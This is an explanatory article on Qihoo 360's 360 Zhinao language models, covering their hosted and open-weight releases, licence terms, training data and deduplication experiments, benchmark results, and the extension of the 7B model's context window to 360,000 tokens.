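# Qihoo 360's 360 Zhinao language models and their open-weight releases

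## Which 360 Zhinao models exist, and on what terms can they be used?

Qihoo 360 makes 360 Zhinao (360智脑), a family of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. "Zhinao" means roughly "intelligent brain", and English-language sources often call the family "360 Smart Brain". Qihoo 360 is a Chinese internet security company that Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong founded in 2005. It makes antivirus software, a web browser and a search engine, and its shares trade in Shanghai under the name 360 Security Technology.

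Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words, parts of words or single Chinese characters. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a "7B" model has about seven billion of them. Developers start with a base model, which only predicts the next token, then train it further to produce a chat model that answers requests. The simplest form of this further training, supervised fine-tuning, uses example requests paired with good answers. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once, and 360's labels 4K, 32K and 360K mean about 4,000, 32,000 and 360,000 tokens.

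Some Zhinao models are hosted on 360's servers, and customers use them through the company's products or a paid interface. Others are open-weight, which means anyone can download the parameters, whether or not 360 has published the training data and the full training method.

The table below lists the downloadable and hosted models by date, with one undated entry at the end. Dates for the downloadable models come from the release log in Qihoo 360's *360Zhinao3* (2025), the README file of the third generation. Dates for the hosted models come from news reports, the company's annual report and its price lists.

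| Date | Model or event | Access | Size disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March 2023 | First public demonstration | On stage only | None |
| 26 April 2023 | "360 Smart Brain", on a "360GPT" model | Test inside 360's search | None |
| 13 June 2023 | 360 Zhinao 4.0 | Hosted, by application | Conflicting figures |
| September 2023 | 360 Zhinao opens to the public | Hosted | "Hundred-billion" scale |
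| 11–12 April 2024 | 360Zhinao-7B: base model; 4K, 32K and 360K chat models | Download | 7B |
| 20 May 2024 | llama3-8B-360Zhinao-360k-Instruct | Download | 8B |
| 23 May 2024 | 360Zhinao-search; 360Zhinao-1.8B-Reranking | Download | 1.8B for the reranker |
| 18 November 2024 | 360Zhinao2-7B: base model; 4K, 32K and 360K chat models | Download | 7B |
| 14 April 2025 | 360Zhinao3-7B; 360Zhinao3-7B-Instruct; 360Zhinao3-7B-O1.5 | Download | 7B |
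| On sale in April 2026 | deepseek-v3-360gpt-pro; qwen-plus-360gpt-pro; 360zhinao-turbo-qwen-plus | Hosted, paid | None |
| 8 May 2026 | 360zhinao-turbo-doubao-seed-1-8 | Hosted, paid | None |
| Undated | 360zhinao-pro-qwen-plus | Hosted, paid | None |

### The hosted models

Lv (2023), in *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*, reported for Yicai Global that the chatbot gave many wrong answers on stage at its first showing in late March 2023, and that Zhou said Chinese models were two to three years behind GPT-4. Zhou gave another demonstration on 26 April. A company profile from that June, the World Internet Conference's *360 Group* (2023), describes Smart Brain as a range of products built on "a 360GPT model". So the "360gpt" label on later price lists dates from the first weeks of the project and is not a new line that replaced Zhinao. Neither account gives a version number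 for what Zhou showed that spring.

360 introduced version 4.0 on 13 June 2023. Twelve days earlier, a headline in DoNews' *周鸿祎*, a news archive on Zhou, had recorded the launch of a Zhinao vision model. According to Lv, version 4.0 could process text, pictures, speech and video, and 360 had already put it into its browser, search engine and security software. Zhou now said Chinese models were level with GPT-3.5. Li reported in *360 releases Smart Brain*, for the Chinese outlet Jiemian, that individual users could apply for a closed beta on the company's website.

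Sources disagree on the model's size. Li reports that Zhou put it at "tens of billions" of parameters, while the company's annual report for that year, 三六零's *2023 年年度报告* (2024), gives 千亿参数, "a hundred billion parameters" (三六零, "three six zero", is the company's Chinese name). The most likely explanation is a translation error, since Chinese counts large numbers in units of a hundred million and 百亿 (ten billion) is one character away from 千亿 (a hundred billion). The annual report is the better source because it is the company's own filing, but it gives only an order of magnitude. Its discussion of the model includes no number of training tokens, architecture or benchmark table, only the statement that Zhinao's overall ability is in the first tier of Chinese models. The technical report that 360 links in its release log is for the downloadable 360Zhinao-7B, not this model.

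According to the same filing, 360 opened Zhinao to the public in September 2023, after the model was in the first batch to clear the registration that China requires of such services. The filing also describes Zhinao as one of four Chinese models that passed the country's first official test of conformity with large-model standards that December. The pass is weak evidence of quality, because conformity with a standard is not performance and 360 was itself a lead organisation in the national working group on large-model standards.

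Unitalk's *AI360*, a page in a third-party app catalogue, lists four more hosted models: 360GPT2 Pro, 360GPT Pro, 360GPT Turbo and 360GPT Turbo Responsibility 8K. In 360's own recent listings, "pro" and "turbo" entries differ in price and context window, and 360 gives no parameter counts for either. The model with an "o1"-style name in 360's release log, 360Zhinao3-7B-O1.5, is available to download.

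Customers of the hosted models accept a user agreement dated 20 November 2024 (360, 2024). Applicants fill in a form about their intended use, and 360 contacts them before it opens access. The agreement grants a personal, non-transferable and non-exclusive licence and forbids "commercial sales, reproduction, distribution, or other commercial activities" without prior written permission. This restriction seems inconsistent with the paid interface that 360 advertises to enterprises. Read literally, it would require a firm to get permission before reselling a service built on the interface, though 360 seems unlikely to enforce it that way against paying customers. 360 also reserves the right to update the platform, after which older versions may stop working. The agreement describes the training data only vaguely, as including but not limited to information from public internet sources, with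 automatic and manual filtering for sensitive content.

### What the platform sells in 2026

The agreement also includes a warning that some services may call third-party systems. By 2026 this had become central to the product. 360's platform, now called SmartBrain API in English, passes requests to models from several companies. In early April 2026, SmartBrain API's provider page for Zhinao, *360智脑*, had three entries, each pairing a 360 model with another developer's model.

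For one of the three, qwen-plus-360gpt-pro, the platform calls 360gpt-pro first and falls back to Alibaba's qwen-plus if resources run short. The description of another, deepseek-v3-360gpt-pro, mentions scores above GPT-4.5 on mathematics and code, but those scores are for DeepSeek's V3, not 360gpt-pro. A month later 360 added SmartBrain API's *360zhinao-turbo-doubao-seed-1-8* (2026), whose name combines the Zhinao label with the name of a ByteDance model. It has a 32,000-token window and costs 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens.

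360 describes SmartBrain API's *360zhinao-pro-qwen-plus* as an "aggregated virtual model" (聚合虚拟模型) that switches between 360zhinao-pro and qwen-plus depending on which performs better. 360 says it bills each request at the rate of the model that handled it, and gives no publication date for the entry. The name may suggest that 360 built a new model from Qwen or merged the two, but the description supports neither reading. It covers only routing, so it is not evidence of how 360 trained 360zhinao-pro, or on what.

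The billing rule matters more than it looks, because the two models behind the name have quite different terms:

| | Context window (tokens) | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline entry | 65,536 | ¥0.8 | ¥2 |
| qwen-plus-latest (Alibaba) | 1,000,000 | ¥0.8 | ¥2 |
| 360gpt-pro (360) | 32,192 | ¥2 | ¥5 |

The headline price is Alibaba's. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs ¥0.01 if it goes to Qwen and ¥0.025 if it goes to 360's model. A 50,000-token prompt fits the advertised context window but not that of 360gpt-pro, so it presumably has to go to Qwen. The description uses the name "360zhinao-pro", while the list of providers uses "360gpt-pro". These may well be two labels for one model, but 360 does not say so. The platform lists the whole entry under the Qwen series, not Zhinao.

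### The downloadable models

A user who downloads a model avoids most of this, since the file stays the same whatever 360 does to its platform. A DoNews headline dated 28 March 2024 reported Zhou's plan to publish a 7-billion-parameter Zhinao model, and the models followed two weeks later. The 360Zhinao model card gives the release date as 11 April in one place and 12 April in another. 360 uploaded the licence file for one of the chat models on the 11th, so the files may have gone up that day and the announcement the next. Besides the base model and the three chat models, 360 published compressed copies of the chat models, which need less memory because they store most parameters in four bits instead of sixteen.

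Two releases in May 2024 carry the Zhinao name but aren't part of the 7B series. One is llama3-8B-360Zhinao-360k-Instruct, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 with the context window extended to 360K tokens, so Meta's licence also applies to it. The other is a pair of models for search rather than chat. 360Zhinao-search finds documents that match a query, and 360Zhinao-1.8B-Reranking puts the results in a better order.

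360Zhinao2-7B, released in November 2024, had the same line-up as the first generation. But 360Zhinao3-7B, released in April 2025, came as a base model, a chat model (now labelled "Instruct") and O1.5, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. 360 listed no 32K or 360K edition of this third generation, so anyone who wants the 360K context window from 360's own 7B series has to use an earlier one.

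This appears to be the last general-purpose generation under the name. In mid-2026, Qihoo 360's account on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, also held Zhinao-ChineseModernBert, a 0.3-billion-parameter model that fills in missing words and does not hold conversations. Much of the company's other work there goes by different names, such as Light-IF-14B. The Zhinao team has also worked on related models. According to *360智脑发布Tiny-R1-32B*, a repost on CSDN, it developed the reasoning model Tiny-R1-32B-Preview with Peking University.

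### Licences for the downloadable models

Most people will see these models labelled with the Apache 2.0 licence, but that label is misleading for the first generation. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the licensed material without asking permission, on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notices.

The Apache 2.0 tag on the Hugging Face page for Qihoo 360's first-generation models is accurate for the few Python files in the repository but wrong for the weights. Hugging Face takes the tag from the metadata at the top of the README, *360Zhinao* (2024), where the company wrote "license: apache-2.0". At the bottom of the same README, 360 applies Apache 2.0 only to the repository's source code. The models "support commercial use", but anyone who wants to use them commercially, or to continue training them for commercial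 purposes, must apply to 360 by email. A separate document, the 360 Zhinao Open-Source Model License, governs the details. The README gives no fee, criteria or timetable for these applications.

The tag includes none of this information. LLM Reference's *360Zhinao Models by Qihoo 360*, a catalogue page updated in June 2026, lists the family under "Apache 2.0", approved by the Open Source Initiative, with commercial use "Permitted". The companion page, LLM Reference's *360Zhinao-7B*, adds the label "Open source". LLM Reference most likely copied the tag, since the catalogue gives Hugging Face as the place of release and doesn't mention the email application. The rest of the entry doesn't suggest a close reading either, as it lists one model with a 4K window, although 360 had by then published three generations and windows of up to 360K.

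For the later generations, 360 dropped the requirement to submit a request for commercial use. According to the model card for 360Zhinao2-7B, commercial use is free and needs no request, and the README of 360Zhinao3-7B has the same terms in Chinese. Second-generation pages such as the one for *360Zhinao2-7B-Chat-360K* kept the Apache tag, which is much less misleading there. However, 360 still applied "Apache 2.0" only to the source code. It covered the weights in a separate sentence about commercial use, and that passage doesn't mention redistributing modified versions.

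One could argue that the newer, looser wording also covers the first generation, because it refers to "360Zhinao open-source models" in general. But the 360ZhiNao account on Hugging Face hosts both generations, and the first-generation card there still has the email clause. A lawyer might also argue that the Apache tag itself granted rights. A company that doesn't want to rely on either argument can apply by email, or use 360Zhinao2-7B or 360Zhinao3-7B.

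360's loading instructions for all three generations set an option that lets the software run Python code from the model's repository, so a cautious user will want to read that code first.

None of these licences gives access to the pretraining data, which 360 did not release and describes as 3.4 trillion tokens of mainly Chinese, English and code. The files for *360Zhinao-7B-Base* include only the weights, model code, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), configuration files, documentation and a licence. The weights take up about 15.5 gigabytes across eight files, so at two bytes per parameter the "7B" model has about 7.8 billion parameters. 360 does supply a fine-tuning script with 10,000 sample conversations, but it took those from a public dataset, multiturn_chat_0.8M, and it describes its own 500,000 fine-tuning examples for the second generation as proprietary. Outsiders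 can therefore run these models, inspect their parameters and train them further, but cannot rebuild them from scratch or search the training text for benchmark questions.

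## How was the first 360Zhinao-7B built, and how good was it for its size?

In May 2024, a month after releasing 360Zhinao-7B, 360 published a technical report on how it had trained the model. Most of the report is about data, because 360 believed that a model can perform only as well as its data allows. The base model did very well for its size on exam-style tests of knowledge in Chinese and English, but several rival models scored higher in mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning.

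### The training data

Web pages made up 63.33% of the 3.4-trillion-token training mixture and code 9.25%, or about 2.15 trillion and 0.31 trillion tokens if the shares are of tokens. Later models used much more data. Qwen (2024) trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens that same year, Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion, and 360 trained its own second generation on 10.1 trillion.

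Raw web text is full of menus, spam and copies of other pages, so 360 filtered it in several steps. It began with simple rules that removed documents with too much punctuation, too many very short paragraphs, too many paragraphs ending in an ellipsis, or heavy repetition of sentences and phrases. It set looser thresholds for exam papers so that the rules wouldn't delete them. 360 also used classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to detect junk and judge quality.

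360 also removed duplicate documents, paragraphs and sentences. Repetition on the web is extensive. *Dolma* (2024), which 360 cites, describes an open three-trillion-token corpus in which dropping repeated web addresses cut 53.2% of documents. Dropping exact copies then cut 14.9% of the remaining documents, and removing duplicate paragraphs cut 18.7% of the remaining paragraphs. Deduplicating from coarse to fine is still common practice. The *Olmo 3* (2025) pipeline, for example, removes exact copies, then near-duplicates, then repeated boilerplate.

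For sentences, 360 kept √N of every N copies, so 10,000 copies became 100. Wang, Wang and colleagues at Tencent later found evidence for keeping more than one copy. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), they trained otherwise identical models on differently cleaned text. The models averaged 52.14 across eight benchmarks with one copy of each repeated segment, and 52.90 with a rule that sometimes kept more.

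However, their rule is very different from 360's. A short segment with C copies keeps roughly C × 0.97^(C−1) of them, and always at least one. The number kept rises until there are about 33 copies and then falls back towards one:

| Copies in the corpus | Kept under 360's √N rule | Kept under the Tencent rule (short text) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues found that the most frequent repeats were mostly page templates, navigation menus, copyright notices and advertisements, while the rarer ones were more often ordinary paragraphs and quotations. If 360's web data was similar, the square-root rule kept too much boilerplate and removed too much useful text, unless earlier filters had already removed the boilerplate. Wang and colleagues did not test a square-root rule, so this is only a guess about its effect on the finished model.

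### The model and its tokenizer

The architecture is close to that of Meta's Llama models. The main visible difference is the tokenizer, which has about 158,000 entries, compared with 32,000 for Llama 2. A larger vocabulary can include more whole Chinese words, so Chinese text takes fewer tokens.

The extra entries are also why the "7B" model has about 7.8 billion parameters. Llama 2 7B has roughly 6.5 billion parameters apart from its vocabulary and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. A model with the same dimensions needs two tables of 158,000 × 4,096 numbers, one for input tokens and one for output tokens. Together the tables add 1.3 billion parameters, for a total of 7.8 billion.

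360 changed a few of the usual training settings. It found that training was unstable with Llama 2's value of 10⁻⁵ for a small constant in the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. It also tried several tricks to stabilise training in FP16, a 16-bit number format, before settling on BF16, another 16-bit format that covers a wider range of values. 360 saw less instability with BF16.

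### How 360 tested its data choices

360 tested each candidate filter by training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, because training a 7B model each time would have taken far too much computation. Half of the tokens came from a fixed base mixture and half from the data being tested. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so each test run needed about 1/150 as much as the final run.

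360 planned to compare small models on OpenCompass, the open-source evaluation toolkit it also used for its published scores. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) lists eight abilities that OpenCompass covers, including language comprehension, knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. But 360 found OpenCompass unstable and not sensitive enough to tell models of this size apart. It kept only the more useful OpenCompass tests and built its own suite, 360Eval, from public datasets for reading comprehension, classification, extraction, translation, exams and summarisation.

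In a third check, the "SFT evaluation", 360 fine-tuned each test model into a chat model and scored its answers with a reward model, a model trained on human preferences between answers.

The average scores before and after each kind of deduplication were:

| Duplicates removed | 360Eval | OpenCompass | SFT evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 18.52 → 18.77 | 32.59 → 32.84 | 45.40 → 46.25 |
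| Paragraphs (30% setting) | 21.00 → 23.17 | 32.29 → 34.61 | 47.92 → 53.04 |
| Sentences | 20.57 → 21.21 | 33.80 → 32.94 | Rose to 52.64 |

The document result is very weak. The 360Eval average rose, but it would have fallen without classification, which went from 32.45 to 37.60. The exam score fell from 12.31 to 8.98. The OpenCompass gain depends on the language category, which rose from 59.62 to 63.46. Every language score in 360's deduplication tables is a multiple of 1/104, so the category is probably a single test with 104 questions. If so, the language gain is four more correct answers.

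360's text also doesn't match its tables here. The text reports improvements of 1.47% on the SFT evaluation, 0.99% on 360Eval and 0.02% on OpenCompass, and 360 concludes that its own two tests are more sensitive than OpenCompass. The tables show gains of 0.85 points on the SFT evaluation and 0.25 points on both 360Eval and OpenCompass. Converting these gains to relative changes doesn't produce the figures in the text either.

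360 writes that deduplicating sentences "significantly improves" performance on 360Eval and the SFT evaluation. The 360Eval score rose by 0.64 points, while the OpenCompass score fell by 0.86. "Significantly" can't mean statistically significant here, because 360 gives one score per setting and doesn't estimate how much scores vary between identical runs.

Other researchers have measured that variation at a similar scale. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that random starting values and data order alone can move accuracy by 2–4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. That is almost the same set-up as 360's. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that scores on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, varied over a 1.7-point range among the last 30 saved versions of a single one-billion-parameter model.

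Averages over many benchmarks are steadier. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model's average ranged from 54.0 to 54.5 across three runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only 0.1 points for a 1.6-billion-parameter model, but those runs shared the first 90% of training, so they probably understate the variation. By most of these estimates, a gain of 0.25 points could easily be chance.

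*ReScraper* (2026) tested such a claim properly by training a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two cleaned corpora. Every run on one corpus beat every run on the other, and a standard statistical test confirmed the difference.

The paragraph result is much more convincing. 360 tried five settings from 10% to 50%, and 30% scored best on all three evaluations, with gains of more than two points on each. This is good evidence for removing repeated paragraphs, but much weaker evidence that 30% is the right amount, because the scores seem to vary randomly by about a point. The 10% setting scored 0.73 points below no deduplication on 360Eval but 1.76 points above it on OpenCompass.

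This experiment also gives some support to 360's claim about sensitivity. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models divided by the average score. Across the six paragraph runs, the signal was about 13% for 360Eval and 7% for OpenCompass. But Heineman and colleagues found that signal alone is a poor guide to whether a small-scale ranking holds for larger models. The ratio of signal to noise does predict this, but 360 published no measure of noise.

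Removing duplicate documents may still have been the right choice. 360 found that it raised the loss (prediction error) on the training data but lowered it on separate validation text, as one would expect if duplicates had been making the training data too easy. The small effect on benchmarks also fits later work. Wang and colleagues cut their corpus from 6.28 trillion to 1.01 trillion tokens by document deduplication alone, and the average score fell only from 51.89 to 51.51.

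### From base model to chat model

When 360 began fine-tuning in early 2023, it prioritized quantity. It added each new batch of human annotations and each open dataset as it became available, and performance improved. By the middle of the year it had more than 10 million pairs of requests and answers, too many to clean, so it cut the set to about 600,000. Staff grouped the data by source, rated a sample from each and discarded the worst sources. They then labelled some examples by topic and difficulty and trained a Zhinao model to label the rest.

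360 found that adding some high-quality English data, generally under 5% of the total, helped even on its all-Chinese internal tests. It attributes this to the pretrained model already linking the two languages, so that training in one carries over to the other. That seems plausible, but 360 also says the open English data was generally better than the open Chinese data, which might account for some of the gain.

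Because models of this size are unreliable at arithmetic, 360 trained the model to handle mathematics and reasoning by writing Python code that computes the answer. Staff checked each of the training examples for this. Special markers around the code let a separate program find and run it. Anyone who downloads the chat model has to supply that program, or they may get code instead of a number.

360 also worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a chat model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. It collected human preferences for more than 1.5 million pairs of answers. Its reward models picked the preferred answer in about 70–75% of validation pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and larger reward models were more accurate.

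The benefits were uneven. On general requests, 360 reports only "a little improvement on average". The translation model in its browser improved much more and mixed Chinese and English less often. A model for agents, which act by calling other software, made more accurate calls. 360 gives no scores for either improvement. It thinks narrow tasks are easier because the preference data is more focused and because simple rules can detect some errors exactly, such as stray English in a Chinese translation. The downloadable 4K chat model probably doesn't include this work, since 360 describes it as trained with "standard SFT".

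### How it scored

360Zhinao's model card compares 15 base models with six or seven billion parameters. 360 took the other models' scores from the official OpenCompass platform and tested its own model using OpenCompass's standard procedure.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 360Zhinao-7B | Rank | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | Chinese multiple-choice exams, from school to professional level | 74.11 | 1 | Qwen1.5-7B, 73.57 |
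| MMLU | English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 67.44 | 1 | InternLM2-7B, 65.5 |
| CMMLU | A Chinese counterpart of MMLU | 72.38 | 2 | Yi-6B, 73.5 |
| AGIEval | Admission and qualification exams written for people | 49.49 | 3 | Qwen1.5-7B, 50.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene | 83.05 | 1 | InternLM2-7B, 79.6 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 78.59 | 1 | ChatGLM3-6B, 77.1 |
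| GSM8K | School word problems in arithmetic | 53.83 | 5 | InternLM2-7B, 70.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 16.38 | 4 | Qwen1.5-7B, 20.36 |
| HumanEval | Writing Python functions that pass tests | 35.98 | 4 | Qwen1.5-7B, 53.05 |
| MBPP | Short, basic Python tasks | 42.4 | 2 (tied) | ChatGLM3-6B, 57.2 |
| BBH | Difficult tasks, many needing several steps of reasoning | 43.95 | 6 | ChatGLM3-6B, 66.2 |
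| Average | | 56.15 | 3 | ChatGLM3-6B, 58.67 |

InternLM2-7B came second with an average of 58.01. 360 calls its model's overall performance "outstanding" and says it ranked first on four benchmarks. That is correct, although its lead on C-Eval is only half a point.

360Zhinao-7B's overall average combines strong results in knowledge and language with weak ones in mathematics, code and reasoning. On the six knowledge and language tests at the top of the table, it averages 70.8, almost four points ahead of the next model, Qwen1.5-7B. On the five tests of mathematics, code and reasoning, it averages 38.5, against 49.6 for ChatGLM3-6B and 47.8 for InternLM2-7B. In spring 2024 it was a strong choice for answering factual questions in Chinese but a poor one for solving problems.

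The evidence for the chat model is thinner. 360 tested it on MT-bench, which has 80 two-part conversations in eight categories such as writing, role-play and coding. GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10. 360Zhinao-7B-Chat averaged 6.20, Baichuan2-7B-Chat 6.01 and Qwen-7B-Chat 5.99. Its lead over Qwen came entirely from the follow-up questions (5.88 against 5.40), as Qwen was slightly ahead on the opening ones. On 360's internal set of 1,100 prompts, the two models scored 0.79 and 0.77 respectively.

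Both chat comparisons used the first version of Qwen, although Qwen1.5 was already out and 360 included it in its base-model table and in its tests of the 32K and 360K chat models. It isn't clear why 360 left it out of these comparisons. Beating the older model by 0.2 points is weak evidence of how 360Zhinao-7B-Chat compared with the best 7B chat models of the time.

### Contamination and safety

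A model can score high on an exam because its training data contained the questions, so developers often search for benchmark questions in their training text and remove them, a step called decontamination. 360 says it skipped this step while trying out data, to save computation. It cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as evidence that low levels of contamination do not make comparisons unfair. It says its own experiments agree, but gives no figures for them in that passage, which is about the small test runs. 360 also doesn't say there whether it decontaminated the final model's data.

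This matters more than usual because 360 deliberately filtered exam papers less strictly than other web pages, and four of the eleven benchmarks consist of exam-style questions. Keeping exam papers is a legitimate way to teach a model their content, and it would raise these scores even if the training data contained no benchmark questions. It also makes it more likely that the data did contain some. Exam papers can't easily explain the model's first places on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, so at least part of its strength probably has other causes.

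360 published results on the model's knowledge, reasoning, conversation and handling of long documents, but none on its safety. It did not report whether the chat model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to get around its restrictions or produces biased or false statements. This is surprising for a security company, and anyone who wanted to offer the model to the public would have had to do this testing themselves.

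## How was the context window stretched to 360,000 tokens, and did it work?

360 extended the context window of 360Zhinao-7B from 4K to 360K tokens by changing one constant in the model's position encoding and then training it on a modest amount of long text. The resulting model could find a single sentence hidden almost anywhere in 360,000 tokens. There is much less evidence that it could reason over that much text, and it usually did worse than 360's 32K model on documents short enough for both.

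### How the model keeps track of position

Language models like 360 Zhinao use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with the ones before it. Attention does not account for word order by itself, so developers add information about each token's position. 360, like most makers of open models, does this with rotary position embedding (RoPE).

The model runs many attention "heads" in parallel, and each head represents a token as a list of d numbers. RoPE groups these into d/2 pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow a little further for each position in the text. Pair i turns by this many radians per token:

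θᵢ = base^(−2i/d), for i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

When the model compares two tokens, their positions affect the result only through the distance m between them, which sets the angles mθᵢ. The first pair turns by one radian per token whatever the base, so it completes a full turn about every six tokens. Later pairs turn more slowly and can track longer distances. Because the exponent is negative, a larger base slows every pair except the first, and it slows the last pair most.

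In the configuration file for the 4K chat model, 360Zhinao lists 4,096 numbers per token and 32 heads, so d is 128 and there are 64 pairs. The slowest pair, i = 63, needs 2π × base^(126/128) tokens for a full turn:

| RoPE base | Where 360 used it | Tokens for a full turn | Turn across that window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4K model | 54,000 | 27° |
| 1,000,000 | Early 32K experiments | 5.1 million | 2.3° |
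| 50,000,000 | Released 32K and 360K models | 238 million | 0.5° (at 360K) |

During the original training on 4,096-token texts, the slowest pair turned by only 27 degrees. At 360,000 tokens with the same base, it would have made more than six full turns, mostly through angles that never occurred in that training. With a base of 50 million, it turns less than one degree over the same length.

Avoiding unfamiliar angles is not enough to make a model use long texts well, though. In *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with a base of only 500. This avoids unfamiliar angles in a different way, by making even the slow pairs complete full turns during training. The model predicted the next word well in texts of 128,000 tokens, but it couldn't retrieve information from a text of just 1,000 tokens.

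Their explanation is that a model must attend more to a relevant token than to a random one, however far back it is. Under simple assumptions, this holds at distance m only if the sum of cos(mθᵢ) over all pairs is positive, and a larger base keeps the sum positive over longer distances. Men and colleagues calculated the smallest base that works for each window: 640,000 for 32K, 36 million for 256K and 64 million for 512K. They give no figure for 360K, but interpolation suggests about 47 million. So 360's base of 50 million is probably just enough, while 1 million is enough for 32K but far too small for 360K.

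A large base makes long-range retrieval possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the model still has to learn retrieval from data. The base may also have an upper limit. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) proposes a ceiling of one divided by the rounding precision of the arithmetic. For the 32-bit numbers that 360 used to store the rotation speeds, that is about 8.4 million, a sixth of the base 360 chose. If this ceiling and the lower limit were both strict, no base could work for 360K. The retrieval results below suggest that the ceiling, at least, is not strict.

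### The two training stages

The *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) describes the first stage. 360 raised the base and continued pretraining with a 32K window on about 5 billion tokens, 0.15% of the 3.4 trillion used in the original training. It then fine-tuned the model on its general examples and on long ones, some of which its annotators had labelled at the full 32K length.

The second stage extended the context window to 360,000 tokens. 360 had few human-labelled examples of that length, so it generated the rest. One type consisted of questions about a collection of documents from the company's own database, and the other of questions about different segments of a single long text. Processing such long texts takes a lot of compute, so 360 put several questions about each text into one conversation, which let the model learn from several answers per pass. This kind of data probably teaches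 a model to locate a passage better than it teaches it to combine distant ones, since a question about one segment can be answered from that segment alone.

360 first trained at this length with Megatron-LM, a library for training across many GPUs, but had to remove its attention masks to save memory. A mask is a grid that marks which tokens may attend to which, and a full grid for 360,000 tokens has about 130 billion cells. 360 later switched to Ring Attention, which splits a long text across GPUs, and found that this method needed far fewer machines for similar efficiency.

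At first 360 raised the RoPE base in two steps, to 1 million for 32K and then to 50 million for 360K. The 32K model did well on ordinary long documents and the 360K model did well at retrieval, but the 360K model had become notably worse at 32K tasks. 360 therefore used a base of 50 million from the first stage onwards. It found that this made no difference to the 32K model and greatly reduced the 360K model's decline on 32K tasks.

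A likely reason is that changing the RoPE base a second time disrupts the position signal the model has only just learned to use. For example, the middle pair of dimensions rotates seven times more slowly with a base of 50 million than with a base of 1 million. But 360 published no scores for the two-step version, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Results on ordinary long documents

360 tested both models on LongBench, a collection of 21 long-document tasks in Chinese, English and code. It reported five groups of tasks, which it chose as the most relevant to practical use in Chinese. ChatGLM3-6B-32k, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was the closest rival:

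| Task group | ChatGLM3-6B-32k | 360Zhinao-7B-Chat-32K | 360Zhinao-7B-Chat-360K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 62.3 | 57.18 | 52.82 |
| Questions on several documents | 44.8 | 48.06 | 48.01 |
| Summarisation | 17.8 | 15.03 | 14.4 |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 42 | 44 | 41.25 |
| Code completion | 56.2 | 61.64 | 39.75 |
| Average | 44.62 | 45.18 | 39.25 |
| Average without code | 41.73 | 41.07 | 39.12 |

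360 says its 32K model had the best score among models with under 10 billion parameters. That is true in this table, but the lead is about half a point and depends on the code tasks, which are in Python, C# and Java rather than Chinese. ChatGLM3 is slightly ahead on the other four groups of tasks.

360 also left out a sixth group of tasks. In the group's Chinese task, the model is given 30 passages and must pick the one that matches a summary (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023, *LongBench*). ChatGLM3 scores 94.0 on this task on the LongBench leaderboard, and 360's 32K model would have needed about 91.2 to keep its overall lead. It may have reached that, since 360's models do well at retrieval, but without the score it is safer to call the two models level.

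The 360K model lost 22 points on code completion. That loss accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in its average score. 360 says this happened because the second-stage data had no code, and that adding code in later experiments helped to fix the problem. The score for questions on a single document also fell by more than four points, but the task has only 200 questions, so some of that drop could be chance.

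These scores measure how much ability the 360K model kept, but not how well it uses its new window. The Chinese tasks have average lengths of 6,700 to 22,300 characters. 360 says the window holds about 500,000 characters, so even the longest task fills less than 5% of it on average.

### Finding a needle

To check the full window, 360 used needle-in-a-haystack tests. The tester hides a short passage, the needle, in a long text and asks a question about it, then repeats this at many depths and text lengths. 360 ran three versions:

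- The city-and-number version hides a sentence that gives a random city's "special magic" number, seven digits long. The 360K model scored 100%.
- The original English version hides a recommendation to eat a sandwich in a San Francisco park among essays by the investor Paul Graham.
- 360's Chinese version hides a story about a shop clerk, Wang Mang, in Chinese novels and asks who his boss is. The answer is Liu Xiu.

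360 calls the city-and-number test "relatively easy", because a magic number stands out in ordinary prose. The original needle is harder to pick out because Graham's essays are about Silicon Valley and often mention San Francisco. Some of 360's models with perfect scores on the city-and-number test still struggled with the original version, and 360 describes its results there as less stable.

On the model card, however, 360Zhinao says the model "could achieve over 98% accuracy" on both the English and the Chinese tests. Both statements can be true, since an average of 98% leaves room for a few bad spots. But the figure may not be the share of questions the model answered correctly. In the scoring rules that 360Zhinao published a month later for its Llama 3 model, an answer without the expected words still gets partial credit for resembling the reference text. The Chinese rule also gives full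 marks to any answer that contains Liu Xiu's name. Wang Mang and Liu Xiu were rival rulers in the first century, so a model might occasionally name Liu without having found the needle.

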